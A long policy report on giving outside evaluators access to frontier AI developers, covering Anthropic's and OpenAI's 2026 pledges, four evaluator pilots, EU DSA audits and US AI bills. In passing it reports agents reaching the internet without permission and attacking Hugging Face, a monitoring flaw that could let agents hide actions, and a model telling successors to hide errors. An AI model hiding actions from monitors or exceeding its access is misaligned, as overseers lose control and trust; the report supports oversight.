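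Because audit conclusions go out of date, Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing governance and safety culture once or twice a year, running extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and using software to monitor settings that change daily. The auditor would list the conditions each conclusion depends on and withdraw the conclusion if any of them stopped holding. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can.

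Boards and governments should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because that depends on how much danger people should bear in exchange for a model's benefits. An auditor can tell them how strong the evidence is. The public has long mistaken financial audits for guarantees that there is no fraud, and it could misunderstand AI audits in the same way if the reports contain only a grade or the word "passed".

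A more useful report on the 5,000 deployments would state that the auditor drew 300 registered deployments at random and found that each had a review dated before first use. It would give the upper bound of about 50 failures and state whether the auditor had compared the register with computing records. It would also state whether anyone had judged the quality of the reviews, since the claim would be true even if the company had approved every model in five minutes.

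## Placing outside evaluators inside an AI company

An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access to its internal systems and people, and can watch a training run or a test while staff can still stop it. An auditor who visits once a year mostly sees records of past decisions. At OpenAI, an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and an evaluator in the same office might have heard about that access.

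Embedding evaluators has drawbacks for both sides. Evaluators who spend months at a company get to know its staff and hope to be invited back, which can soften their reports. They also learn secrets that a rival would pay for. How much these problems matter depends largely on the contract, which determines what the evaluators can investigate, whom they can talk to and what they can publish.

### The September pledges

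In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. According to Reuters, he said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the pledge and spoke of "employee-like access". Days later OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

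Both phrases about access are unclear. An engineer at a developer can usually search much of the code, read colleagues' internal messages and ask them questions in person. But developers keep some projects secret from most of their staff. Employees also can't publish what they learn, so an evaluator with exactly the same rights could learn a great deal and be unable to share it.

In October, METR offered a more precise standard in a proposal for assessing a developer's alignment work. Evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the training code and the company's simulation tools, as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Anyone can apply this test by listing the systems that a company researcher on the same subject can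 open and checking how many the evaluator can open.

OpenAI had set out its principles on 22 September, in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted outsiders to examine its safety cases for training, testing, internal use and release. They would check whether the evidence was sound, whether training methods rewarded deception, and whether staff had followed the conditions in each safety case. The last check goes well beyond testing a model because it covers people's conduct. Under the principles, developers also get time to fix problems before publication and can request redactions.

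### Anthropic's choice of Faculty

Anthropic announced in September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could examine and how they would report their findings.

Accenture is also one of Anthropic's commercial partners. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help large organisations adopt Anthropic's Claude models, and Accenture said it would train about 30,000 staff to use them. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict at Enron, where it audited the company's accounts while also selling it consulting services.

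Nobody has shown that the partnership has influenced Faculty's work, which had barely begun. A large consulting firm can also supply more people than a small non-profit and depends less on any one client. But readers will need to know how much Accenture earns from selling services based on Claude, and whether anyone in charge of those sales can influence the evaluators' pay or edit their report. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical" if people are to trust what evaluators report.

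Anthropic was also negotiating with other evaluators in October. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while the two sides established a working relationship. This is partly reasonable, since a newcomer may misread a test or reveal a secret by accident. But a new evaluator also has the most to gain from a second contract, and its first report is subject to the company's approval. If the policy applies to Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator will have less freedom than Amodei promised.

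### A trial at OpenAI in July

OpenAI had tried embedding outside evaluators before either chief executive made his pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Their investigation of the Hugging Face attack overlapped with this work but was separate from it.

The two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since repaired all the flaws affecting the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified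 the repairs.

The trial is good evidence that outsiders with internal access can find faults a company has missed, even in three weeks. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from this summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Readers therefore could not tell whether an important finding had been removed.

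### The four pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people in charge of them; Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining models' behaviour; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the calculations inside a model to explain what it does.

Apollo Research described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce described its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers all four organisations and includes general protocols on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. In the table, a checkpoint is a saved version of a model from partway through its training.

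| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Investigate whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them or their successors | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitor training runs, trace unwanted behaviour and help correct it |
| Length | Four months, with six people | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
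| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and data, monitoring records, authorised staff | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, including at least one used only internally; raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety cases | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Pay | Unclear | METR takes no payment for risk assessments | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Unclear |
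| Redaction right | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI redacts confidential information | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information; no results on internal-only models | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Appeal | OpenAI's general dispute procedure | OpenAI's general dispute procedure | OpenAI's executives, then the Safety and Security Committee, or the committee directly | OpenAI's general dispute procedure |

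Goodfire's findings, unlike those of the others, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may help OpenAI a great deal, but a company that helps correct a model is badly placed to judge whether the correction worked.

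### What the evaluators can investigate

Apollo is to test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that strong tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that staff could detect the reasoning behind it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI had already found one reason for concern when GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for its successors to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

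Tests of a finished model might not settle these claims. In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo found that models can behave differently when they know they are being tested. It also found that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what their grader rewards over what the user asked for. Evaluators who can compare checkpoints can see when such a change began and which rewards preceded it.

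Specific claims make it hard for either side to argue afterwards about what the evaluators were supposed to show. But evaluators may then ignore a serious problem that no claim covers. METR has more freedom because it sets its own priorities within one training run and can change them as it learns more, as long as it stays within the agreed access and resources.

Choosing the largest run also makes it harder for OpenAI to offer a well-behaved one, but it leaves out every other run, perhaps including the training behind the research model that attacked Hugging Face. METR's October proposal described a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". A second METR study, of monitoring, would be broader than the July trial, but the two sides had not yet agreed on its scope.

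None of the pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. OpenAI's September principles had included a similar question, about whether staff had followed the conditions in a safety case. Transluce will see safety-case documents, but its task is to review tests. A follow-up of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, would give it information on how test results influence release decisions, so it could begin to assess OpenAI's management as well as its models.

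### Information that OpenAI can withhold

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what evaluators may receive, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents. Each evaluator gets only what it needs for its own assessment. Transluce can ask for more as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant the request.

OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it might be unfavourable. This promise is valuable but hard to enforce, because an evaluator who hasn't seen a document can't judge why the company withheld it.

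Intellectual property is likely to cause the most disputes. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers regard as crucial secrets can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. Developers closely guard the design of their models, for example, and the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn had worried about designs that let a model reason for longer while writing less down. Apollo has to judge whether people could detect a model's harmful reasoning. Without details of the design, it could report what it found in the written reasoning but not how much reasoning the model had left unwritten.

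A company could let one or two evaluators read such a document in a secure room and leave it out of the public report. If it refused even that, someone outside the product teams could read the document and decide whether the refusal was justified.

### Conversations with staff

Documents seldom explain why someone ignored a warning or restarted a test, so evaluators also need to talk to employees. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

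Suppose an engineer who isn't on the list notices that staff have switched off a monitor. She tells an Apollo researcher over lunch that she has something to discuss, and he has to inform OpenAI before hearing the details. Her managers might then learn that she approached an outsider. Most people in her position would probably say nothing, particularly after the autumn's dismissals.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. OpenAI describes somewhat broader access. It says it also offers Transluce access to researchers "who can provide context", and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

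Access to every Slack channel would be hard to justify, since messages can include medical details, legal advice and plans for unreleased products. A company could instead give evaluators the channels for the training run or test they are studying. After Hugging Face, those channels might have shown who knew about the agents' message board in June and what they told their managers.

Under a procedure that OpenAI calls attestation, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

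The procedure protects OpenAI from errors, since an employee may repeat a rumour or misunderstand another team's work. But it also lets the company judge its own employees' testimony. OpenAI could decline to confirm an embarrassing account without denying it, and readers would learn only that something was missing. Anthropic's looser rule for conversations with METR makes it easier for evaluators to hear such accounts.

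### Vetting the evaluators

OpenAI has to approve each Transluce employee who works on site, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Few companies would give outsiders access to their most valuable models without such checks, and an evaluator who owns shares in a rival should not work there.

A company that can reject individual evaluators might keep out a capable critic. OpenAI's security staff reportedly suspected Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, of leaking, which he denies. A company might sincerely consider someone in his position a risk, while the evaluating organization considers that person the best choice for the job. An outside security firm could do the background checks, with the company allowed to object only on grounds listed in the contract. The evaluating organization could publish the number of people the company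 rejected.

In October the companies were also discussing whether to ban evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but only a few organisations can do this work. An evaluator limited to one developer would depend on it more and could not compare its practices with a competitor's. The ban would do less damage if it applied to individual researchers rather than whole organisations. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, which address part of this problem.

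### Control over the published report

Two people told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies feared that the findings would reveal trade secrets. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

Both companies disputed part of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions and pointed to the freedom it gives evaluators it already knows. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said it usually redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. The July trial was an exception, since METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions independently.

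Evaluators had published their own minimum conditions in September. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, have signed their open letter. The conditions are independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The last condition matters because a company can punish an evaluator without changing the report, by not inviting them back. Rumman Chowdhury told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

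The November terms are better than July's. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and detection, and will list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how the removal affects that conclusion. Apollo calls this right to describe its own limits "meta-transparency". Transluce has editorial control of its report and has promised to disclose every request for more access, the response and the effect on its findings.

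Transluce's terms also bar it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because outsiders have no other way to test these models, and one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack was among them. If Transluce found a similar danger during the pilot, the board's Safety and Security Committee would read about it in the unredacted report, but the public would not. OpenAI has some reason for secrecy, because details of an unreleased model could help a competitor or an attacker. Letting Transluce publish its main conclusion after a fixed delay would still protect most of that information.

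### Appeals to the board's committee

If an evaluator objects to a redaction, someone other than the executive who ordered it needs to settle the dispute. Transluce first raises a disagreement with its contact at OpenAI, and can then take it to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that isn't enough, it can go to the committee directly, which gives the committee information that managers haven't selected.

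The committee is independent of the company's managers but not of OpenAI as a whole, and it may be slow to decide. In a six-week pilot, a dispute that takes three weeks to settle uses up half of the evaluator's time. A contract could avoid this by requiring an answer within, say, five working days and extending the pilot if the answer is late.

### Whether the pilots meet the pledge

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalls that in his last week at the company, evaluators were negotiating over small improvements. He asked colleagues why there was anything to negotiate when Altman had promised continued access, and nobody had a good answer.

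Ahmad replied to the critics that OpenAI was giving evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Gaby Raila, a company spokesperson, told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships and share what it learns. OpenAI presents the pilots as part of its commitments under the September White House accord.

The reply about standards is partly right. AEF-1, the standard that Transluce will use to document its working conditions, covers evaluations in general and doesn't settle whether an evaluator should have Slack access. A short pilot is also a reasonable way to discover security problems before giving more people access. But Altman made his promise knowing that no such standards existed. OpenAI could have described November's terms as a first step towards that promise and given dates for the next steps.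 Apart from the planned follow-up with Transluce, OpenAI's plans for deeper access are still vague.

Some critics nevertheless welcome the work. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, calls METR's task extremely narrow but thinks the four projects are reasonable if better ones follow. thezvi is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to. The pilots fall short of the September pledge, but they give outsiders access to more than the released products most evaluators have had to work with.

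### Who should pay

Evaluators who refuse a developer's fees can still rely on its resources. OpenAI's researchers each use about $600 of AI processing a day on average, and some use more than $7,000, according to ITPro. At those rates, Apollo's six people would use between about $300,000 and $3.6 million over 85 days. A non-profit would struggle to pay the higher figure, so it may have to accept free computing from the company it is checking.

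Outside evaluators also have far fewer staff than the developers. Apollo is sending six people, and METR and Redwood sent one each in July. Jasmine Wang's estimate of the share of staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* implies that the leading developers have roughly 14,000 to 17,000 employees. Evaluators don't need to match that number because they can sample the companies' work, but six people can't follow every training run at even one developer.

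| Who pays | Who normally chooses the evaluator | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Money is available at once | The evaluator can lose its next contract |
| Philanthropic donors | The evaluator offers and the developer accepts | There is no fee for the developer to withdraw | Donors may change their priorities |
| A pooled fund | The fund | No single developer controls the evaluator's income | Developers can leave a voluntary fund |
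| A levy set by law | A regulator or public body | Developers can't opt out | It needs legislation, and a later government can weaken it |

Philanthropy has filled part of the funding gap, but Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, consider it too unpredictable and too small. Some donors also have conflicts of interest. For example, the OpenAI Foundation plans to support independent testing, but an evaluator of OpenAI that relied on the foundation's grants would depend on the body that controls the company.

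Koivula and Tlaie instead want each leading developer to pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. On mid-2025 figures, this came to about $10–50 million per company. A developer that spent $200 billion a year would owe $100 million. Even $10 million would pay for as many as ten AAL-2 audits at Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate. An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would rotate between companies after a set period.

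A practical weakness of the proposal is that Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to find the first members and provide the initial money. If the forum also influenced the fund's rules, evaluators might no longer depend on a single client but still depend on the industry. A levy would remove that dependence, but a fund could start sooner.

The Gujarat experiment supports paying evaluators from a central fund, especially when someone else repeats part of their work. At an AI developer, though, changing who pays evaluators solves only part of the problem. The Hugging Face investigators worried about deterring other companies even though METR took no fee. A fund could reduce this pressure by negotiating one standard access contract for all its evaluators. A company that disliked one report would then have to accept the next evaluator on the same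 terms or explain publicly why it was leaving the fund.

### How to read the first reports

Transluce's six-week placement will end around mid-January 2027, and Apollo's will last four months. Their reports should be judged partly on what the evaluators asked for, because an evaluator that received everything it requested may have had excellent access or may have asked only for what it expected to get.

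A log of requests would help readers tell the difference. The invented entries below show how a company's answer changes what a finding means.

| Request | Company's answer | Consequence for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts from one training run | Supplied in two days | The evaluator could count the alerts that staff had ignored |
| Transcripts of employees using an unreleased model | Supplied 200 that the company had chosen | A clean result reveals little about the other transcripts |
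| Interview with the engineer who restarted a test | Refused to protect confidential work | The report can't establish why the test restarted |
| Permission to publish a test's failure rate | Redacted as intellectual property | Readers have to trust the evaluator's description of the result |

The log should also include dates, because a company can say it supplied records even if they arrived on the last day, when they are of little use. In the Hugging Face investigation, the fuller set of transcripts arrived only on the third and last visit.

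Redactions need a similar explanation. The number of deleted words matters less than whether a conclusion has lost its main evidence. Because the Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings, its members could publish a short statement on whether the public version gives the same overall impression. They could also say whether the full version contained a serious finding about a model used only inside the company, without describing the finding.

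A report should also give at least the number and subjects of the employees' statements that the company declined to confirm. If OpenAI declined to confirm one statement out of thirty, the reason may be a simple misunderstanding, but if it declined eight, all about monitoring, readers would have grounds to ask the board for an explanation.

Finally, readers should check whether the evaluators returned to test the fixes. A company that receives a finding before publication can truthfully say, on the day the report appears, that it has fixed the problem, as OpenAI did with most of what METR and Redwood found in July. Until outsiders repeat the test, the public has only the company's word that the fix works.

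## Making checks a legal duty

OpenAI decided how much its embedded evaluators could see, and it can offer less access next time. A law can set a minimum level of access that developers can't negotiate away. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, sets such a minimum for the largest online platforms, which have now published three rounds of audits under it.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

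The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Their owners must assess and reduce the risks the service creates, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these rules and can fine owners up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, as Peers explains in *Digital Services Act* (2026).

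Article 41 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, also requires each company to have a compliance function that is independent of its operations, with "sufficient authority, stature and resources" and access to the company's management body. The head of compliance reports directly to that body and can't be removed without that body's approval. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no comparable protection, because its members depend on the company's leaders for reappointment. But the regulated company is often a subsidiary, such as Google Ireland Limited, whose compliance head may not have access to Alphabet's directors in California.

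Once a year, an outside auditor checks whether the company has complied with the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The company hires the auditor and, as Google (2025) notes in its response to one audit, pays for the work. The company must publish the auditor's report, including recommendations on anything that fell short, and say how it will respond.

OpenAI will soon have to do the same. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which gives the company until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. The duties cover ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, as Vermeulen and Lemoine explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). An audit of that function will probably reveal little about training runs or tests of unreleased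 models.

### Compliance officers after two years

*Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), by the accounting firm KPMG, is the best summary of how the compliance functions are doing, though KPMG is an interested party because it audits TikTok under the DSA. It compares the second-round audits of 23 services. On each of the seven parts of Article 41, at least 88% of services received a fully positive opinion. All the negative opinions concerned one platform, which KPMG doesn't name.

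Auditors often found too few governance controls to rely on, so they had to test directly whether the companies had complied. They also found missing approvals from heads of compliance and weak evidence of the compliance function's authority and reporting lines. The law made nearly every company set up this function within two years, but the published results contain much less evidence about whether a compliance officer has ever delayed a product.

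### The first two rounds of audits

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round, published in late 2024. They gave a separate opinion on each duty. Of these opinions, 72% were positive, 17% were positive with comments and 11% were negative. In the second round, a year later, the figures were 79%, 15% and 6%. Even so, Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that 19 of the 23 services in that round received a negative overall opinion.

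Auditors found the most faults where the law is specific. For example, a platform must promptly tell anyone who reports illegal content what it decided and how to challenge the decision. In the second round, 43% of audit reports contained a negative opinion on that duty. Auditors can check compliance by sampling messages and their dates.

KPMG describes the overall trend as steady improvement, but its percentages leave out duties on which auditors gave no opinion. If an auditor gives a negative opinion one year and none the next, as happened at X, the figures improve even if the company has changed nothing.

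### Auditors who gave no opinion

X hired FTI Consulting for its first audit. The Commission was already investigating whether X had properly assessed and reduced its service's risks, and FTI gave negative opinions on some of the same duties. It found, for instance, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system affected those risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, saying the Commission might disagree. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no opinion on the duties under investigation, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025).

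BDO was following guidance from an industry group that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group says auditors should often withhold an opinion on a duty the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. Albert thinks auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, EY gave no opinion on 14 of Facebook's duties for this reason.

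Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds nothing in the law that lets auditors skip these duties. The auditors' reason is also weak in practice, because an auditor can give an opinion on the evidence it has and explain what it couldn't see, as FTI did at X. A second examination would also be most useful at companies under investigation.

Many platforms had published their third audits by 1 December 2026. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found that many auditors had again declined to judge whether platforms had met duties that were under investigation. KPMG gave no opinion on how TikTok protects children, and Deloitte left seven areas out of its audit of the online shop Shein.

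A platform that changes auditors doesn't always get a more lenient one. KPMG audited the Chinese marketplace AliExpress in the first round of DSA audits, but by the third its auditor was FTI, which concluded that the company had not shown that its safeguards against illegal products were effective enough. FTI also rated the pornography site Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for the second year running. Audits under the DSA can be critical, but this depends heavily on which firm the platform hires.

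### Rules that the companies defined

The DSA uses words such as "timely" and "frequently" without giving numbers. EY's contract with Meta made Meta responsible for defining them and ruled out legal interpretation by EY. Facebook defined a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours. It defined posting illegal content "frequently" as seven violations in a year, after which it would block the user in the affected country for 24 hours. Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. PwC had the same problem when it assessed Facebook's privacy programme for US regulators, because Facebook also set the criteria for that assessment.

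Publishing the definitions is somewhat useful because a regulator or campaigner can now argue that seven violations is too many. But an auditor who accepts the definitions can miss an obvious failure. For example, the DSA requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram offered one but didn't keep it switched on, and EY did not mention this.

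The auditors were weakest on the risks most relevant to a comparison with AI. They mainly checked whether a company had a procedure for assessing risks, rather than whether it had found the right risks. EY, KPMG and Deloitte all said they gave no opinion on the design or operation of the algorithms. The civil liberties group Liberties compared two rounds of the companies' own risk reports and found no meaningful change in how they dealt with threats to elections.

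Audit results also depend on how thoroughly the auditor checks. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how eight platforms let influencers disclose paid content. All eight passed, but their auditors interpreted the duty differently and tested compliance with varying rigour, so a pass from one auditor can't be compared with a pass from another.

### Enforcement by the Commission

AliExpress is the clearest case of a regulator finding what an auditor had left unexamined. In the first round of audits, its auditor gave no opinion on the company's duties to assess and reduce risk. In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for breaching those duties. The Commission's investigators ran their own tests and found that the site recommended or advertised many illegal products before removing them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fines AliExpress €550m as moderation failures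 leave users at risk*. The company also hadn't properly checked whether it had enough staff to review suspicious products.

This was the largest of the first three DSA fines. The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025 and the marketplace Temu €200 million in May 2026, as Jahangir reports in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (2026). X was fined over its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and its restrictions on researchers. The Commission calculated that X's reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each badge application, according to Fabbri's *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (2026). In November 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding that TikTok was also in breach.

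The Commission fined X two years after opening its investigation, and it had still not finished investigating X's risk assessments. A leading AI company releases about six major models in two years. An AI regulator working at the Commission's pace would often judge models that the company had already replaced.

### AI laws and proposals compared

Most laws on advanced AI apply to developers based on the number of calculations used to train a model, and many also depend on the company's size.

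| Law or proposal | Who must comply | Checks | Dates and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Named people responsible for risk, internal assurance, and outside evaluators for most new models | Duties since August 2025 and fines since August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
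| California SB 53 | Developers using more than 10²⁶ calculations; the main duties need annual revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework that covers governance and the use of outside evaluators; no compulsory audit | In force since January 2026; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Broadly the same companies as SB 53 | A published framework and incident reports within 72 hours; no compulsory audit | From 1 January 2027; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
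| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | An independent audit every year | Audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations, with two tiers based on revenue and spending | A yearly compliance audit, plus a review by a licensed verifier for the largest | In committee in September 2026 |
| California SB 813 (bill) | Developers that choose to take part | Certification by private bodies approved by the state | Introduced in 2025; did not pass that year |
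| California AB 1405 (bill) | AI auditors | Registration with the state and rules on independence | Introduced in 2025; did not pass that year |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Signed in September 2026; no legal penalties |

The EU's code demands the most of a company's internal structure. It is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to make a board committee or another independent body responsible for overseeing risk, and to name an executive to support and monitor the work on risk. That executive can't also be in charge of research or product development. OpenAI has one vice-president for both research and safety, so someone else would have to do this monitoring.

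Signatories must also assign someone, such as a head of internal audit, to assure the board that these arrangements work. Developers without an internal audit function can comply with an equivalent. The code's signs of a healthy risk culture are staff who can challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk, and anonymous surveys showing that people feel able to raise concerns. A board could track similar measures itself.

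The code requires independent outside evaluators to test a new model unless the model is no more dangerous than one already shown to be safe enough, or the developer searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The second exception is realistic while so few organisations can do the work, but a search may also fail because the developer offered poor terms. Regulators would therefore need to see the terms offered as well as the advertisement for evaluators.

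California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. A developer that makes little use of outsiders can comply by saying so. The framework is legally enforceable, but the developer writes it and can revise it if it publishes its reasons. Developers generally have 72 hours to report a serious incident in New York and 15 days in California.

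Illinois's SB 315 requires an independent audit every year, which those two laws do not. The first audits aren't due until 2028, so there is still time to settle what auditors should examine. If that isn't settled, Illinois could repeat the first round of DSA audits, in which auditors had no agreed standard for judging a company's risk assessment and mostly checked its procedures.

The two California bills were about who does the checking. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify developers, and its original version offered certified companies a defence in some lawsuits. This would give companies a strong reason to take part, but also a reason to look for the easiest certifier. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, a way to report their misconduct and limits on conflicts of interest. It would have helped customers identify a bad auditor, but developers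 could still have chosen any auditor on the register.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It divides companies into two tiers based on their revenue and AI development spending for the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Because a company must meet both tests, one that spends billions but sells nothing would be exempt from the main duties.

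Large developers would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. Neither would be allowed to have a financial interest in the other, but the developer could pay the auditor. A company could still pass the audit by following a framework that requires very little.

Under the bill, a verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce would also judge whether a very large developer's framework, governance and monitoring reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Applicants for a licence would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and explain their methods. The department would also set minimum requirements for frameworks and for the verifiers' assessments.

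The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model that the verifier had approved turned out not to meet the required level of safety. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. It would therefore have a financial reason to report problems, whereas most auditors hired by the company they examine have a reason to leave them out. But catastrophes are rare, and a lenient verifier might keep its licence for years before anything exposed its mistakes. Repeat checks like those in the Gujarat pollution experiment would catch leniency sooner. The bill would also require a congressional watchdog to report every year on whether auditors remain independent of the industry, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

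The bill's definition of acceptable risk is a harder problem, because it requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. Private verifiers can judge whether a filter works, but they have no special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept in return for better medicines or cheaper software. Congress or the department could set that limit and leave verifiers to check whether a company is within it.

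The bill has moved slowly. In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach the House floor in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Like the whistleblower bill, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by January 2027.

The bill began as part of a larger draft, the Great American AI Act, which would also override state laws on how companies build AI models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the override would last three years. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would move to the federal level. Developers would have one set of rules, and federal audits could begin earlier than those in Illinois, because the bill sets a deadline of one year after it becomes law. But if Congress passed the override with weaker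 audits, Illinois could lose a stronger check than the federal one replacing it.

### The White House accord

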